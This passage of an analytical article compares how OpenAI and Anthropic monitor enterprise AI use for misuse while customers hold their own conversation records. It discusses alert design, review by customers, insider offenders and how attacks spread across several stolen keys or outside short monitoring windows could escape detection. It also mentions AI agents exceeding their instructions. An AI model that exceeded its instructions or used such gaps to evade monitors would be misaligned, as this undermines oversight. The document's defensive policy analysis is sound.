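This interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that retention was essential, because it let some customers use these models without stored records for almost three months. Even if Anthropic considered those customers unlikely to misuse the models, their keys could still be stolen, and the theft of business customers' credentials was one of its reasons for retention. Commercial pressure seems the most likely reason for the change, though Anthropic may also have judged the risk acceptable for a short time.

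The public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened on 23 November. As Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers of the Mythos and Fable models must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but they can now keep them in their own cloud storage. The provider then keeps none of this text, though the total amount stored stays the same.

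Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of these records asynchronously, alongside the real-time classifiers. When the scans find a possible problem, they create an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, the alert contains information such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* adds that it contains no prompts or responses.

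The two systems compare as follows.

| | OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Storage that the customer controls | The customer's own Amazon or Google cloud storage |
| Who controls access | The customer, through encrypted storage | The customer, with its own encryption keys |
| What automated systems read | Related interactions, individually and together | Stored prompts and responses, sometimes with the model's reasoning |
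| What the provider's staff receive | The category and severity of an alert | An alert and metadata, without the text |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
| Who can act | OpenAI can enforce its rules after an alert | The customer decides how to respond, and Anthropic's usage policies still apply |
| What falls outside | Suspected abuse images, and API features that need stored data | Uploaded files, batch results and managed agent sessions |

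The designs are very similar and differ most clearly in how the companies describe enforcement. OpenAI plans to use its signal to decide whether it needs to act against a customer. Anthropic puts more emphasis on the customer's response. It is less clear when Anthropic would step in, for example if a customer kept ignoring its alerts.

In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that flags would go directly to customers, whose staff would "take it from there". Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, has since told Metz that the company will also receive an alert. The alerts will give Anthropic some idea of how often a customer sets off the monitor, but it can't check why.

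### What customers can use now

Both companies announced more than they have released. The table shows the position at the end of November 2026.

| Feature | First announced | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing with the customer's storage | 19 August | Rollout began in September |
| Private Safety Processing with text on OpenAI's servers | 19 August | OpenAI documents a version called Private Retention |
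| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google | 1 September | Public beta for eligible customers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Microsoft Foundry | 1 September | Still to come |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | At its DevDay conference | Closed alpha test with a small group of companies |

The September date comes from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI's documentation now lists the system as an option for zero data retention and refers readers to a technical white paper, which the company had also promised for September.

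The same documentation shows that OpenAI's offer is more conditional than its preview suggested. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after notifying the customers in writing, and move them to Private Retention. It then stores the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and rules out human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI promised in the August preview that customers would control the keys for this kind of storage. The documentation's summary of Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the keys.

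OpenAI can instead impose "Safety Retention" if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read any content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. For a customer under suspicion, this is close to the human review that Anthropic's June policy allowed for flagged conversations, so the two companies' policies differed less than the contrast between 30 days and zero retention suggests.

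Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's beta covers requests sent through the Messages API in a workspace set up for the purpose. Confidential files that a company uploads through a different Anthropic interface don't automatically get the same protection.

Customers pay for the storage, and Turow expects the cost to be immaterial. That is plausible for text. At about four bytes per token, a million conversations of 20,000 tokens each would take up 80 gigabytes. If the system stored every request in full, including the repeated turns, the 50-turn conversations described earlier would take up about 2 terabytes, which is still modest for a large company. Customers may also pay to read, encrypt and transfer the data.

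### When customers review their own flags

Customers who hold their own records also take over most of the reviewing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams that they now have to staff the alert queue. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound likewise argues that zero data retention in OpenAI's system moves the work of investigating an incident to the customer rather than removing it.

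This should often improve the decisions, because the company knows what it has authorised. Most of the sessions that Snowflake's detector flagged were legitimate work, and a reviewer at Anthropic would have struggled to tell that from the transcripts alone.

Customers differ in how many reviewers they can spare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's staff have 100,000 conversations a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. At five minutes each, reviewing the 100 false alarms takes more than eight hours a day. A large bank has enough staff to do that. At the same error rate, a law firm with 500 conversations a day would get one false alarm every two days. Reviewing it would take little time, but the firm may have nobody trained to recognise the rare real case.

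The reviewer may also have trouble finding the text of a flagged conversation. Exame reports that Anthropic's system stores its records in a protected format that even the customer's own staff can't read directly, although the customer holds the keys. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts. Both accounts could be true if the team uses the transcript ID to look up the conversation in the company's ordinary logs, but this is an inference. A company that kept no readable logs might then know only the name of the harm that was flagged. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* already advises customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock to store prompts and responses for their own evaluation, and recommends that API customers set up human review.

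#### An offender inside the company

The provider's announcements rest on the assumption that the customer wants to catch the offender. That is reasonable when an outsider has stolen a key or an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, because the customer is then the victim. It is less safe when the offender works for the customer, because the person who receives the alert could be the forger, his friend or his manager. A company might also prefer to handle a serious case quietly, particularly if reporting it to the police would be embarrassing.

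Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's September announcement discusses this conflict of interest, so these risks are inferences from the design. Large companies have some protection because they already monitor for misuse by insiders, usually through a separate security team. Small companies often can't provide a reviewer who is independent of the people under review.

The risk is greatest when the company as a whole is the offender. The company would then learn from an alert that the monitor had noticed something, and in which conversations. The provider would still receive its own alert, and it can refuse to offer the system to customers it doesn't trust. But the provider could no longer read the conversations to check whether the company's explanation was true.

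OpenAI's appeals process creates a different problem for innocent customers. They can investigate an alert in their own systems and choose to share the relevant text if they want to contest OpenAI's decision. A law firm wrongly flagged for discussing a client's hacking charge might have to either accept the penalty or show OpenAI the conversation that zero data retention was supposed to protect. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

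### Patterns across several customers

A provider that holds all the records can search for the same behaviour in different companies' accounts. This is harder when each customer keeps its own records. Suppose a thief steals API keys from three companies and uses each for a third of an attack. Each company's storage contains only its own third. If no third looks bad enough to raise an alert, nobody sees the attack. If all three raise alerts, the provider learns that three customers had a problem in the same category during the same week, but it can't compare the wording of the conversations to see whether one person was responsible.

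This too is an inference. Both companies want to detect misuse across accounts, but their public descriptions focus on a single customer's accounts and don't explain how a monitor would combine text that different customers have encrypted separately. For Amazon Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, so Anthropic may have even less to compare.

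Providers that don't retain the text of conversations still keep other evidence that can link accounts. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account details, billing information and usage statistics. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing helped Anthropic connect the accounts in the distillation campaigns, and a provider could still compare these without the text. Most of those accounts were fraudulent and would have had trouble getting approval for zero data retention. The missing text matters most when someone uses a stolen key to a genuine account.

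Limits on the use of conversation records can also make it harder to improve the monitor's accuracy. Exame reports that Anthropic doesn't use the stored data to train its classifiers. This promise is important to customers, but it means that Anthropic can't study the text of a missed attack or a false alarm unless the customer chooses to share it. A customer's report may establish that an alert was wrong without showing what caused the error.

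### Personal accounts

None of these arrangements covers people who use a chatbot through a personal account. Anthropic said in June that its new rule changed nothing for the Free, Pro and Max plans because the company already kept their prompts and answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's zero data retention has never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans.

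OpenAI tells users that it monitors them. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists preventing fraud, illegal activity and misuse among its reasons for using personal data, and says that this includes "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". OpenAI's privacy terms also say that it receives information from outside security and safety partners. These documents don't tell a user what a monitor has recorded about her or how close she is to a threshold.

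A bank can keep its conversations in its own cloud and have a cleared employee review them, but someone who tells ChatGPT about her illness or her marriage has no such choice. A stranger at OpenAI may read her conversation if a classifier flags it. Since most flags for rare harms are wrong, many of the conversations that reviewers open will be innocent.

Providers can reasonably reply that a personal account has no security team behind it, so nobody reviews the conversations unless the provider does. In the Tumbler Ridge case, an alert sent to the account holder would have gone to the attacker herself.

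Stored conversations can also reach people with whom neither the user nor the provider meant to share them. OpenAI tried to keep that attacker's chat logs secret and failed. Few people would object to disclosure after a mass killing, but an innocent person's record could become evidence in a divorce or a dispute with an employer. A provider can prevent this by deleting the text, but not by placing limits on its own staff.

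When a company holds its own conversation records, its employees' prompts are less exposed to reviewers at Anthropic or OpenAI. But if the monitor flags a conversation, the employer reviews it. An employee who asked the company's chatbot about a medical condition might well prefer a reviewer they don't know.

### Is storage really necessary?

The privacy objection to storing conversations is that it exposes everyone in order to catch a few. The records can leak, courts can demand them, and the provider can change its rules, as Anthropic did in both directions within a few months. Customers who had built products on the promise of zero data retention had to accept the 30-day rule in June or do without the newest models.

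Providers reply that some attacks leave no other trace, and Gogia agrees that a system has to store something to detect behaviour over time. But this doesn't settle how much it has to store, who should hold the data or for how long. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI originally disagreed about how much raw text the provider needs in addition to the alerts. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since largely accepted OpenAI's division.

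The length of storage remains poorly justified. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't show that detection needs 30 days. In September it also left open how long a stretch of traffic its monitor examines together, which could be much shorter than the storage period. If the forger asks one question every $d$ days and the monitor looks back over $w$ days, it can see at most

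$$\left\lfloor \frac{w}{d} \right\rfloor + 1$$

of his questions at once. With a question every week, a 30-day window holds all four. A ten-day window holds two and a three-day window only one. Storing text for 30 days while searching three days at a time would give customers most of the privacy risk and little of the protection, so the length of the window matters as much as the storage period.

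Willing adds that a promise about retention doesn't determine which country's law applies to the remaining data. OpenAI's documentation supports her point. Customers can choose the region where OpenAI stores their content, but system data may go elsewhere. Willing advises buyers to ask separately about prompts, logs, metadata and safety signals, since a promise of "zero" retention may cover only some of them.

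### What outsiders can check

Most public information about both systems comes from the companies or from customers who helped design them. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic's partners were a self-selected group of large buyers, so their approval shows that the system suits large banks and technology companies but doesn't show that it catches attackers. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's September announcement gives recall or a false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how much detection the companies gave up when they moved the records, or how many innocent conversations the scans flag.

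Customers also have to trust the promise that no employee can read the text. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible, since security teams have long worked with alerts instead of raw data, but hard to verify. Customers can inspect their own storage and access logs, but it is much harder to establish what happens to the text while the provider's software is reading it, because the software has to decrypt it first.

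Hardware may help with this. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the processor that the machine's operator can't look into. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement identifying the program running there, which a customer can check against the program it agreed to. OpenAI's Private Inference uses confidential computing to hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model is processing them.

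A monitor could run inside the same protected area and release only the category and severity of an alert. The customer would then have technical evidence, not just a contract, that the provider's staff couldn't read the text. But attestation identifies a program without showing that it is harmless, so someone still has to check the code for ways it could reveal more than it should, and check it again whenever it changes. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals and incident handling. Monitors need frequent updates to keep up with new kinds of misuse, so a provider that wants outsiders to check each version may respond to attackers more slowly.
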